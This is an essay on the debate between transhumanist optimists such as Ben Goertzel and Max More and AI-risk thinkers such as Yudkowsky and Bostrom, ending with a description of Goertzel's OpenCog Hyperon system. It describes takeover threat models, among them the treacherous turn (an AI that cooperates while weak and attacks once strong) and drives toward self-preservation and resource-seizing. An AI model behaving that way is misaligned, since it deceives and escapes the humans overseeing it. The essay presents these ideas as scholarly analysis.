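# Transhumanist critics of AI doom: Ben Goertzel, Max More and Natasha Vita-More

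## How transhumanists came to disagree about AI, 1988 to 2009

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other limits of human biology. The modern movement began with a small circle of enthusiasts in California in the late 1980s. Many of them looked forward to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Over the next two decades, some people from that circle came to fear it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, eventually concluded that superintelligence will very probably cause human extinction if anyone builds it by anything like current methods. Critics call that claim AI doom. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, made the weaker claim that the risk is grave enough that reducing it matters more than building superintelligence quickly.

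Other transhumanists rejected the claim of near-certain extinction. The best known are Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Ben Goertzel. More is a philosopher who wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, and Vita-More is an artist and designer. Goertzel has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a human can. All five had dealings with the same mailing list or the organisations around it.

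### The extropians

More studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s and became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American organisation that preserves the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. After moving to California, he and a friend who went by T.O. Morrow put out the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. They made 50 copies, according to Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed* (2000), a critical portrait of the movement. An email list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and a first conference in 1994. More used the word "extropy" as a metaphor for the opposite of entropy, not as a technical term. *The Extropian Principles* (More 1998) defines it as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement".

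Extropianism was More's strongly optimistic brand of transhumanism. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) lists its five principles as boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order meant libertarian economics. The extropians trusted markets to produce order without anyone in charge and, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), saw the state as a threat to their personal self-transformation. More later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", which still opposed authoritarian control but dropped some of the free-market doctrine. Vita-More, who married More, wrote manifestos on transhumanist and extropic art and became the institute's president.

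The mailing list mattered more than the magazine. Bostrom recalls that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He names Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and Robin Hanson, an economist, among its more thoughtful regulars. Yudkowsky was also very active on the list, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), which describes the January 2026 debate that reunited him with More, Vita-More and Sandberg.

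Goertzel stayed there only for his 30 free days in the mid-1990s and declined to pay for a subscription. He had posted a suggestion that compassion might be an ethical universal and that not all human dealings are, or should be, economic, and he got some flaming and some rebuttals in the style of Ayn Rand. The extropians' indifference to people whom progress might leave behind bothered him most. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had told an interviewer in 1993 that humans would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket" and that this hardly mattered. Goertzel wanted a "humanist transhumanism" instead. So his optimism about AI never rested on the extropians' faith in markets, and he had thought about machines displacing humanity well before anyone accused him of risking it.

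Bostrom wanted a broader and more academic movement. On 2 February 1998 he used the extropians' mailing list to announce the World Transhumanist Association, which he founded with the British philosopher David Pearce. In the announcement, Bostrom (1998) promised to raise public awareness of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies in question. The association, later renamed Humanity+, was open to social democrats as well as libertarians. It was hardly a break with the extropians, since Max More contributed to its founding FAQ.

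### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky started out in a greater hurry than More. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructs the argument he believed in 1997. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility drops out of any expected-value calculation and people may as well act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to discover what it is, so they need a superintelligence to find out. Building one is therefore right if anything is right. Someone who objected that it would wipe out humanity had to mean either that wiping out humanity was right, or that nothing was right, in which case there was no reason to hold back. He later found many faults in this argument. The worst was his unnoticed assumption that an argument able to compel any mind at all is the same thing as what humans mean by "right".

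In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can repeatedly redesign itself, using the intelligence it gains each time. The goal was the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He wanted the work finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnological weapons to threaten all life on Earth and thought a superintelligence could prevent this. If laws got in the way, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013) to carry out the plan.

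Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his first doubt came that same year. It occurred to him that some people, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. Yudkowsky thought this was a small hole in an otherwise airtight theory, and he tried to fix it by devising a fallback morality for the AI. But to specify a morality in terms a programmer could use, he had to think about what an AI's goals would consist of instead of leaving that to its superior wisdom. This led to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in 2001. "Friendly AI" was his term for AI designed from the start to have goals that stay good for humans.

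Yudkowsky still meant to build it soon. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he decided to stop only in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done. He then adopted the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He reasoned that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk, and that even the best available project can be fatal.

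Yudkowsky wrote these memoirs six to eleven years after the events, with a lesson to teach, and he distrusts his own reconstruction of 1997. *The Plan to Singularity* is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, and it confirms that he was in a hurry.

### The case for caution

Bostrom reached a similar priority through arithmetic. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" opens with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could power 10^42 computations per second, and a human mind needs about 10^17, a civilisation spread across the supercluster could sustain some 10^38 minds at once. Each century of delay in colonising it would lose about that many potential lives.

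The paper then argues that preventing extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

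The conclusion depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Bostrom noted that someone who cares only about people already alive has reason to want speed as well as safety, because ageing will kill those people while they wait. He returned to the question in a 2026 paper. More and Goertzel have always put great weight on deaths from ageing.

"Astronomical Waste" gives a reason to care about extinction, but no reason to expect AI in particular to cause it. The safety wing based that expectation on three further ideas.

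The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might understand human ethics better than any philosopher and still want only to count grains of sand. In 1997, Yudkowsky had believed the opposite.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described several such intermediate goals, including self-preservation, acquiring resources and protecting one's goals from change. In the standard example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to kill people, even though it doesn't hate them, because their atoms could be made into more paperclips. Omohundro presented the paper at the first AGI conference, where Goertzel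 chaired the programme committee.

A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too fast for people to respond to. An AI as good at programming as its makers might rewrite itself and far surpass them within a weekend. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another until its costs fall so low that it can dominate most industries, and asked what could persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an invention on the order of animal or human brains, and he thought AI could be such an invention.

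If intelligence does not bring good goals with it, and most goals give a machine reason to seize resources, then a mistake in building one could be dangerous, and a fast takeoff would leave nobody time to correct it. With a slow takeoff, people might learn from early failures. Max More disagreed with the more dramatic forecasts about how fast the transition would be.

### More's gradual surge

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, February 2002), the two men compared their expectations. Kurzweil is an American inventor known for his charts of exponential progress in computing. More thought people were using "singularity" for three different ideas. Some meant a prediction horizon, a point past which humans can say nothing useful about the future. Others, following Moravec, meant that superintelligent AI would come straight after human-level AI and outpace us,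 leaving humans no guaranteed place in the future. More himself expected a "surge", in which change would be very fast by historical standards but not instantaneous, and people would become posthuman in stages and at different times.

More granted that a single runaway AI was entirely possible, but thought it more likely that superintelligence would emerge from large networks of computers and their users, or from ever closer links between brains and machines. In both cases, humans would be part of what becomes superintelligent. He also expected very long lives to arrive before superintelligence.

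Kurzweil replied with equations in which W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the computing power that a given sum buys. If V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, both grow exponentially. They eventually grow very fast but never become infinite. Moravec objected that inventions multiply one another's effects, so V should grow as exp(W). Then dW/dt = exp(W), and W reaches infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil found that even his own milder assumption gives a true singularity if spending on computers also rises with knowledge, because total computing power then grows as W². He thought the difference between a "wall" and a "surge" depended on a rather subtle choice of assumptions.

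More found the trends compelling but did not accept that they were inevitable. Businesses had used computers for decades before any effect on productivity showed up in the mid-1990s, because firms had to reorganise first. Programming tools were improving slowly. He expected the slower parts of technology and society to hold back the faster ones, perhaps by two years and perhaps by twenty, but admitted he had no way to model the delay. His best guess for the transition was around the middle of the century, and Kurzweil's was 2045, so they disagreed much more about how it would happen than about when.

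Most of the obstacles More cited limit how quickly people and companies adopt a new technology. These obstacles count for less against the hard takeoff that worried Yudkowsky, because an AI that rewrites its own code doesn't have to wait for companies to retrain their staff. The slow progress of programming tools is more relevant, but More expected computers to take over most programming one day and perhaps speed it up greatly.

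He listed biological warfare, a culture turning against change and a meteorite strike as dangers, but not hostile AI. He worried more about the Singularity as a substitute religion, a "Future Rapture" whose believers wait for others to save them. He knew advocates of life extension who neither exercised nor ate well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time.

### The Proactionary Principle

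Two years later, More turned his optimism into a policy rule. In February 2004, the Extropy Institute held its Vital Progress Summit, chaired by Vita-More, to answer a report by President Bush's bioethics council and to oppose the precautionary principle. In the institute's press release (2004), Vita-More argued from personal liberty: "I have a right to make my own choice about my future health."

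The precautionary principle has many versions. More took as his target the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which calls for precautionary measures against a threatened harm even when science has not established cause and effect, and which places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new activity. His replacement, *The Proactionary Principle*, had seven rules in its first version:

- Freedom to innovate is valuable, so those who want to restrict a technology must justify the restriction.
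- Judge risks by the available science and not by popular perception.
- Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
- Treat technological and natural risks alike, and count the benefits of technology in full.
- Count what people lose by giving a technology up, including the risks of whatever they use instead.
- Consider restrictions only where harm is both reasonably probable and severe, and keep them in proportion.
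- In choosing among restrictions, put human and other intelligent life first, immediate threats before distant ones, and irreversible harms before passing ones.

The first rule matters most. When nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous, it favours people who want to go ahead, whereas the Wingspread wording favours those who want to stop. More defended the reversal by arguing that forgoing new technology also kills people, and that a society that had always applied the precautionary principle would have no chlorinated water or X-rays. He added that people learn by acting, so a ban also keeps them from learning what the experiment would have taught. A revised version (2005) added, among other things, a fixed point at which to revisit each decision.

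More's examples were pesticides, modified crops and medicine, and he did not mention AI. People can learn from mistakes in those fields, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. His rules conflict when applied to such a risk. The threat from superintelligence was hypothetical and distant, which lowered its priority, but also severe and irreversible, which raised it. Yudkowsky's rule from late 2002 had already put the whole burden on the builder, the opposite of More's default under the same uncertainty.

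### Goertzel and the Singularity Institute

Goertzel's New York company, Webmind, was trying to create AGI alongside commercial software. It had more than 120 employees, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography of him. In Goertzel (2025), *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he recalls that Yudkowsky visited him there in 2000 to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to write an AGI. Goertzel sees this as the start of a contradiction that has lasted for decades.

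*The Plan to Singularity* confirms the part about Flare, which it describes as one of the project's main components. The warning is harder to date. By Yudkowsky's own account, he had his first doubt in 2000 and did not resolve to stop until late 2002. In *The Extropian Creed*, dated September 2000, Goertzel portrayed him as someone who wanted to build a computer smarter than humans and let it solve the remaining problems, and did not mention danger. Perhaps Yudkowsky visited late that year, when he had just noticed the problem but still intended to build the machine himself. That would fit all the evidence, and the contradiction would look more like a sign that he was partway through changing his mind.

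Goertzel and Yudkowsky stayed on good terms. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book that Goertzel co-edited and now dates to 2005, though the publisher dates it to 2007. Goertzel also became the Singularity Institute's Director of Research, which in 2025 he dated even less accurately, to the "early aughts". In his October 2010 post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he rejected the claim that success in building advanced AGI would probably end the human race. He also wrote there that he was Director of Research while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. That funding dates from 2008. UMBC ebiquity's biography of Goertzel, written between the AGI conferences of 2008 and 2009, also lists him as director.

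Goertzel's role was smaller than his title suggests. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography describes him as overseeing the institute's whole research division, but in 2010 he wrote that he had never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. The arrangement gradually ended after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar and the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. In 2010 he and Vassar still served together on the board of Humanity+, which Goertzel chaired.

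## Goertzel against the Singularity Institute and Bostrom, 2010 to 2015

In 2010, readers left many hostile comments on one of Goertzel's blog posts about OpenCog, his AGI project at the time. Several hoped the project would fail because they thought creating an AGI without proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone. One compared it to the Holocaust. In October, Goertzel replied with his post on the Scary Idea.

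### The Scary Idea

Goertzel used the term "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who progresses toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but disputed that this was "highly likely". He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI could also wipe out humanity, and he worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for mass destruction.

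Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for that claim, so he put one together himself from four premises. A long discussion followed on LessWrong, the rationality forum Yudkowsky had founded.

Goertzel found it "reasonably plausible" that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be indifferent to humans. He wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages crushing other beings, but he wasn't confident either way.

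Some LessWrong readers tried to give this hunch a firmer basis. One appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone weaker. Others replied that the principle assumes you can't take your trading partner apart and build a better one from the pieces, which a superintelligence could do. That reply refutes the economic argument but doesn't settle Goertzel's hunch, which was about what very intelligent minds come to care about. Nobody had any evidence on that.

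**Human values are complex and fragile.** Goertzel took this claim to mean that an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into something with little respect for human values. He answered that human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, so they must be fairly robust.

The most important reply on LessWrong was that Goertzel had misdescribed the problem. On this view, the difficulty is in giving a machine roughly human values in the first place, because programmers underestimate how complicated those values are and settle for crude substitutes. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. The history of human values offers little evidence about such an AI, because everyone in that history had a human brain.

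Goertzel partly agreed. He called human values "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and thought people grasp them mainly through experience and empathy. He saw this as a reason to teach an AGI by living with it instead of writing the values down. But what an upbringing can teach depends on the mind being taught. The LessWrong readers argued over the example of tigers, which sometimes maul the keepers who raised them. One reader, whose sister was a zookeeper, insisted that big cats do form deep bonds with people.

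Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but couldn't estimate the odds, so he didn't accept the claim that one was fairly likely. He considered it very unlikely until some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. A LessWrong reader compared this to nuclear fission. Physicists worked towards the bomb for years, but the explosion was still sudden, and understanding it didn't protect the people underneath. Goertzel could answer that a warning gives people a chance not to trigger a takeoff, but that only helps if everyone able to trigger one holds back.

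Goertzel was not convinced that an AGI had to be provably Friendly to be safe. He had no strong view on how a hard takeoff would go if it started from an AGI that seemed friendly but had no such proof, and he thought experiments with early systems would show which features mattered. He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. It would rest on assumptions about physics that physicists might later revise, and nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with limited computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. His own design, GOLEM, might have kept its original goals while rewriting itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

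Some readers thought Goertzel had the wrong kind of proof in mind. As they understood Yudkowsky, the AI would have to prove to itself, before each change to its own code, that the new version would keep the same values. This demands less than a guarantee against everything that could go wrong in the physical world, but it doesn't help get the right values into the first version.

Goertzel's general complaint was that showing something is possible doesn't show that it is likely. One reader replied that a small probability is enough, and illustrated this with made-up numbers. In the example, stopping to develop a theory of friendliness is worth 0. Going ahead is worth 1 if all goes well and −1,000,000 if humanity dies, which has a 1% chance. The expected value of going ahead is then about −9,999. Even someone who gives this whole account only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise expects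 success, gets about −99, which is still worse than stopping.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that delaying AGI harms nobody. Goertzel thought delay had victims, since AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. He summed this up by saying that if you avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns, "you're killing my grandma". Another reader pointed out that a careless project may build AGI before a cautious one does, and then the caution would save nobody.

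Goertzel wanted to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study their ethics and their thinking. Humanity could then decide whether to build superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He admitted that in the meantime someone might use the early systems to hastily build a superhuman AGI that did terrible things of its own accord, but said this risk differed from the Scary Idea. A LessWrong reader asked what the difference was. The main difference is that the Scary Idea is also an objection to careful builders like Goertzel. But his plan to study early AGIs before deciding what to do next depends on careless builders waiting too.

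### The dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, took up the argument with Goertzel in a written exchange that began in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with a list of views that Muehlhauser thought they shared, and Goertzel did not object. According to the list, both men believed that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology could prevent it. They also believed that humans can enhance themselves by merging with technology and are unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. They thought AGI would probably arrive this century and transform the world. It might destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happens to it, and they agreed that a good result would take careful effort.

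Goertzel complained that people at the institute made a much stronger claim and retreated when he challenged it. His example was Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, who spoke in 2010 to a class that Goertzel and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. As he recalled it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, because a mind picked at random would almost never be friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He proposed to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, and then raise it in a caring way as part of society. Salamon then said only that the risk was above zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

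Goertzel asked the institute to renounce the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the idea was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument. The concession was a win for Goertzel, although the lack of a published argument doesn't make the idea false.

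Earlier in the exchange, Goertzel and Muehlhauser had argued about a superintelligence whose only goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a "stupid" goal, out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that they both defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals, so a machine that was very good at making Mickey Mouses would not be stupid in that sense. He asked why it would ever adopt a different goal.

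In his better answer, Goertzel predicted that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with that goal if people let it interact freely with the world and revise its main goals. He suspected that no real mind could run entirely on explicit goals, because pursuing them takes too much computation. Other processes would determine much of what the system did, and it would drift away from some goals and towards others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said that the institute had none for the opposite view.

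In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel turned the prediction into an "Interdependency Thesis" that different levels of intelligence tend to go with different final goals in the real world. He accepted that the orthogonality thesis might be true "in principle", but wanted to know which combinations of intelligence and goals were likely. In 2025 he claimed that language models refute the orthogonality thesis.

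Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, presents orthogonality as a claim about possible minds, with "some caveats". This claim is enough to refute the view, which Yudkowsky had held in 1997, that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it can't show that bad goals are likely. For that, Bostrom needed a further claim, which Goertzel quoted in the dialogue: building a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" than building one that values human welfare. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. He thought a superintelligence would probably abandon such a dull goal, but pi was a poor example of one, since some humans happily devote years to it.

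Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about Omohundro's drives toward self-preservation and resource-gathering. Goertzel thought the argument for them assumed a population of separate AIs in competition, as in evolution, and would fail if AIs merged into a "mindplex", a network of minds less distinct from one another than human minds are. Muehlhauser replied that the argument didn't require competition, because a machine that makes plans will see that surviving and having more resources help it carry them out. A reader of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* also thought the drives followed from what it means to be intelligent and have goals.

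Muehlhauser was right about the structure of the argument. Goertzel's stronger objection was to the phrase "wide range". Bostrom had said that these intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals, which tells us little about the particular AIs that people will build. Goertzel also doubted that "optimising" would usefully describe a superhuman mind, and compared using the word to a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power".

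Goertzel concluded that both sides were relying mostly on intuition. He strongly felt that a well-raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent, but could argue only that this was plausible, and he thought the institute could do no more for its fears. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a fair description of politics, but it gives the builder the benefit of the doubt, as More's Proactionary Principle does, and whether the builder should have it was part of the dispute.

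### The AI Nanny

That same year, Goertzel asked in a paper whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understood it better. The nanny would be significantly more intelligent than humans but would not keep radically redesigning itself. It would protect people from dangerous technologies, including more advanced AGI, while they worked out what to do next. The proposal suggests that Goertzel did not want superintelligence as soon as possible.

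Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that they would welcome the extra time, but that building such a machine would probably require solving one of the hardest problems in Friendly AI, keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself. Goertzel replied that a nanny needn't rewrite itself in that way. Muehlhauser expected that it would want to, because a more capable machine is better at achieving its goals.

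Even if Goertzel was right about that, the nanny would need good enough values to police the whole world, and people would have to trust it to give up the job. The proposal therefore depends on much of what he thought nobody could guarantee. He later conceded that the arrangement would be a kind of "police state", though he hoped that compassionate ethics and an end to material scarcity would make it unlike any in history.

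### Bostrom's "Superintelligence"

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject the systematic treatment Goertzel had been asking for and helped bring it to public attention. In 2010 Goertzel had named Bostrom as someone who did not accept the Scary Idea, but *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) treats Bostrom's book as a more careful version of that idea.

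Goertzel agreed with much of what Bostrom said. He expected human-level AGI in one or two decades, sooner than most of the experts Bostrom cited, and thought vastly superhuman AI would follow within years. He also agreed that the gap between it and us could be more like the gap between a human and a mouse than the one between Einstein and the village idiot. So he could not reassure anyone by saying that superintelligence was far away or would be only slightly smarter than people.

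Goertzel's main criticism was that Bostrom treats outcomes that can't be ruled out as likely. He compared the orthogonality thesis to the laws of thermodynamics, which allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken devoted to Chairman Mao, though nobody worries about that happening.

Bostrom's text supports some of the charge. His eighth chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and Goertzel reasonably asked why no chapter considered utopia as the default. In a passage on fast takeoffs, Bostrom writes that nobody notices anything unusual before "the game is already lost", which assumes that the AI is hostile. But Goertzel admitted that the book never states outright that AGI built by ordinary science would probably kill everyone. He inferred this from Bostrom's tone and choice of topics. Bostrom also claimed that simple goals are easier to build than human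 ones, which gave him a reason to treat doom as likely and not just possible. Goertzel's 2012 complaint about the lack of evidence was a better objection than the chicken example.

Goertzel's own estimates were no better supported. He thought the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high" and the odds of it saving us from terrorists with other advanced weapons "pretty high". He acknowledged that these were subjective.

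Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely, and proposed experiments on AIs below human level to look for the conditions that produce it. Such experiments could catch a weak system deceiving people, but good behaviour wouldn't show that a system was safe, because in Bostrom's scenario an AI behaves well while it is weak.

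### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mistaken a problem with one kind of AI for a problem with AI in general. They pictured a machine that maximises a reward or pursues a fixed goal. Such a machine might paralyse people's faces into permanent grins if it were told to make them smile. Goertzel turned to David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels for an alternative.

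Weinbaum and Veitas use "open-ended intelligence" to mean a process in which many different interacting agents become increasingly coordinated without any goal set in advance. They see it in evolution, the development of brains, beehives and human societies. Goertzel's example was a growing child, who gets better at achieving goals but also becomes interested in fundamentally different things. A machine that must always keep its original goals could not develop this way. Weinbaum told Goertzel that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other", which directly contradicts orthogonality.

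This is a reasonable objection to treating the paperclip maximiser as a forecast. Goertzel went further and said that the dangers seem less serious if intelligence is open-ended, but that doesn't follow. Humans are one of his models of open-ended intelligence, and they have wiped out many species without a fixed goal of doing so. He called natural selection, his other model, "extremely cruel and wasteful".

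He argued similarly when he returned to Omohundro. If AGIs did compete, he argued, the winners would be those willing to create powerful successors completely unlike themselves, because an AGI that insisted on preserving its identity or its goals would have fewer designs to choose from. That may be true, but humans would not obviously be safer if the winners were the AGIs that cared least about keeping their values.

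### Who should build it

Goertzel also accused Bostrom and Yudkowsky of "vanguardism", the belief that only a small, exceptionally rational group can be trusted with AGI. He quoted Bostrom's suggestion that an international project might have to isolate its scientists and let them communicate through a single vetted channel. Bostrom added that all of humanity could sponsor a project that employed "only a single scientist".

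Goertzel first wrote that Bostrom "almost" recommends this, and a little later that he is "advocating" it. The passages he quoted are more tentative. Bostrom describes what a secure project would perhaps require and what is possible "in principle", and he wants many people to have a say in the project's aims even if few do the work. Goertzel described Bostrom's underlying attitude more accurately. Bostrom did write that trial and error, on which Goertzel's whole programme relied, seemed to have a "quite limited" role in solving the control problem of how to keep a superintelligence safe.

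Goertzel also had political objections. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer, told him that Bostrom's scenario was "the highway to tyranny", because whoever had guns and money would control the chosen few. Goertzel doubted that governments could enforce such a scheme, since they struggle to control even nuclear weapons, which need specialised materials and have far less commercial appeal than AI.

He preferred open-source development, which would draw on insight from around the world and probably lead to several AGIs that had to coordinate. He accepted that terrorists or dictators could copy the code, but guessed that they would move more slowly than everyone else. He also noticed that neither side was getting what it wanted, since Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were driving progress. He presented OpenCog as an attempt to pull AGI away from such companies.

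### How close the shaping must come

Goertzel's best argument in these five years, which defeats the one he attributed to Salamon, was that nobody will pick an AGI at random. People will design it, teach it and live with it, so the proportion of all possible minds that would be friendly is a poor guide to whether the ones we get will be.

That point doesn't defeat the argument Muehlhauser gave Goertzel in 2012, because Muehlhauser didn't mention random minds. He argued that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly pursue the wrong goals, since human wants are complex and fragile and people don't fully understand them. Even a careful engineer could fail to give an AGI the right goals if the range of acceptable goals is narrow, so the question is how narrow it is. An AGI that learned 95% of what people care about might produce a strange but decent world, as Goertzel's view of values as robust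 would suggest, but if Yudkowsky is right, the missing 5% could ruin everything else.

Goertzel's two main ideas are also in tension. He wanted people to shape an AGI's values by raising it well, but he expected a superintelligence to leave its original goals behind as it developed. The more open-ended an AGI is, the less its upbringing determines its eventual goals. A machine with fixed goals, like the paperclip maximiser, is more reassuring in this respect, because it would keep good goals if someone managed to instil them. Goertzel hoped that a cooperative AGI would stay open to feedback and that humans would merge with machines and change along with them, but he said that this route "provides no guarantees".

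Neither side had an AGI to test in 2015. Goertzel thought the way to learn more was to build early AGIs and see how they turned out, and he had been trying to build one with OpenCog since 2008.

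## What Goertzel built instead: OpenCog, SingularityNET and Hyperon, 2008 to 2026

After Webmind, Goertzel and several colleagues built the Novamente Cognition Engine. In 2008 they released large parts of its code as OpenCog, so that anyone could use and improve it. OpenCog was hard to use and scale up. When two of its developers connected it to a neural-network library, it ran far more slowly than the networks. Around 2020 the team began to consider rebuilding it almost from scratch. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe the new system in *OpenCog Hyperon*. They believe it has the breadth to reach human-level intelligence and go beyond it.

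### How Hyperon works

Hyperon stores its knowledge in a network called the Atomspace. Its links can join any number of points, rather than just two as in an ordinary network, and can also point to other links. This lets the network hold statements about statements, such as "Anna doubts that Ben is tall".

Several methods work on this shared network, including logical reasoning, a search that evolves small programs, and a mechanism that allocates attention. Goertzel hopes for "cognitive synergy", in which a method that gets stuck passes its problem to another.

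The methods share a programming language, MeTTa, which *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes as Hyperon's lowest-level "language of thought". MeTTa programs are themselves part of the Atomspace.

One of the 2023 paper's examples shows how an inference works. Suppose the Atomspace holds the entry `(Fact (Human Plato))`, meaning that Plato is human. It also holds `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))`, meaning that anything human is mortal. The dollar sign marks a variable, a blank that can stand for anything. A programmer asks for every `$b` such that some rule says "`$a` implies `$b`" and some fact says `$a`. MeTTa then does the following:

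1. It finds the rule about mortality, so `$a` becomes `(Human $x)` and `$b` becomes `(Mortal $x)`.
2. It looks for a fact that fits `(Human $x)`, and the entry about Plato fits if `$x` is Plato.
3. It puts Plato into `$b` and returns `(Inferred (Mortal Plato))`.

In another example, the rules are that something is green if it is a frog, and is a frog if it croaks and eats flies. Given that Fritz does both, MeTTa infers that he is green. It has no facts about Sam, so when asked about him it returns two conditions to check rather than "false": whether he croaks and whether he eats flies.

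Logic programs have done most of this since the 1970s. MeTTa adds to this by storing its rules as ordinary entries in the Atomspace, where programs can look them up, reason about them, or change them. A MeTTa program can therefore completely rewrite its own code.

### Why Goertzel expects it to be safer

A language model learns by predicting text and stores what it learns in billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way they can read the rule about Plato. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) saw readable knowledge as a safety feature. They proposed a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that if one went wrong, the others could correct it. This would work best if the AGIs could inspect one another's thoughts. They conceded that the community could be powerless if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest.

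They also noted that most AGI researchers doubt that a fully readable system could ever reach advanced AGI on realistic hardware. OpenCog therefore combined readable and unreadable parts, and so does Hyperon. A Hyperon programmer can wrap a neural network inside a single atom, which the rest of the system can use without being able to see how it works. Goertzel's team thinks language models may come to play a significant part in Hyperon. People will be able to read less of the system's reasoning as those models do more of it.

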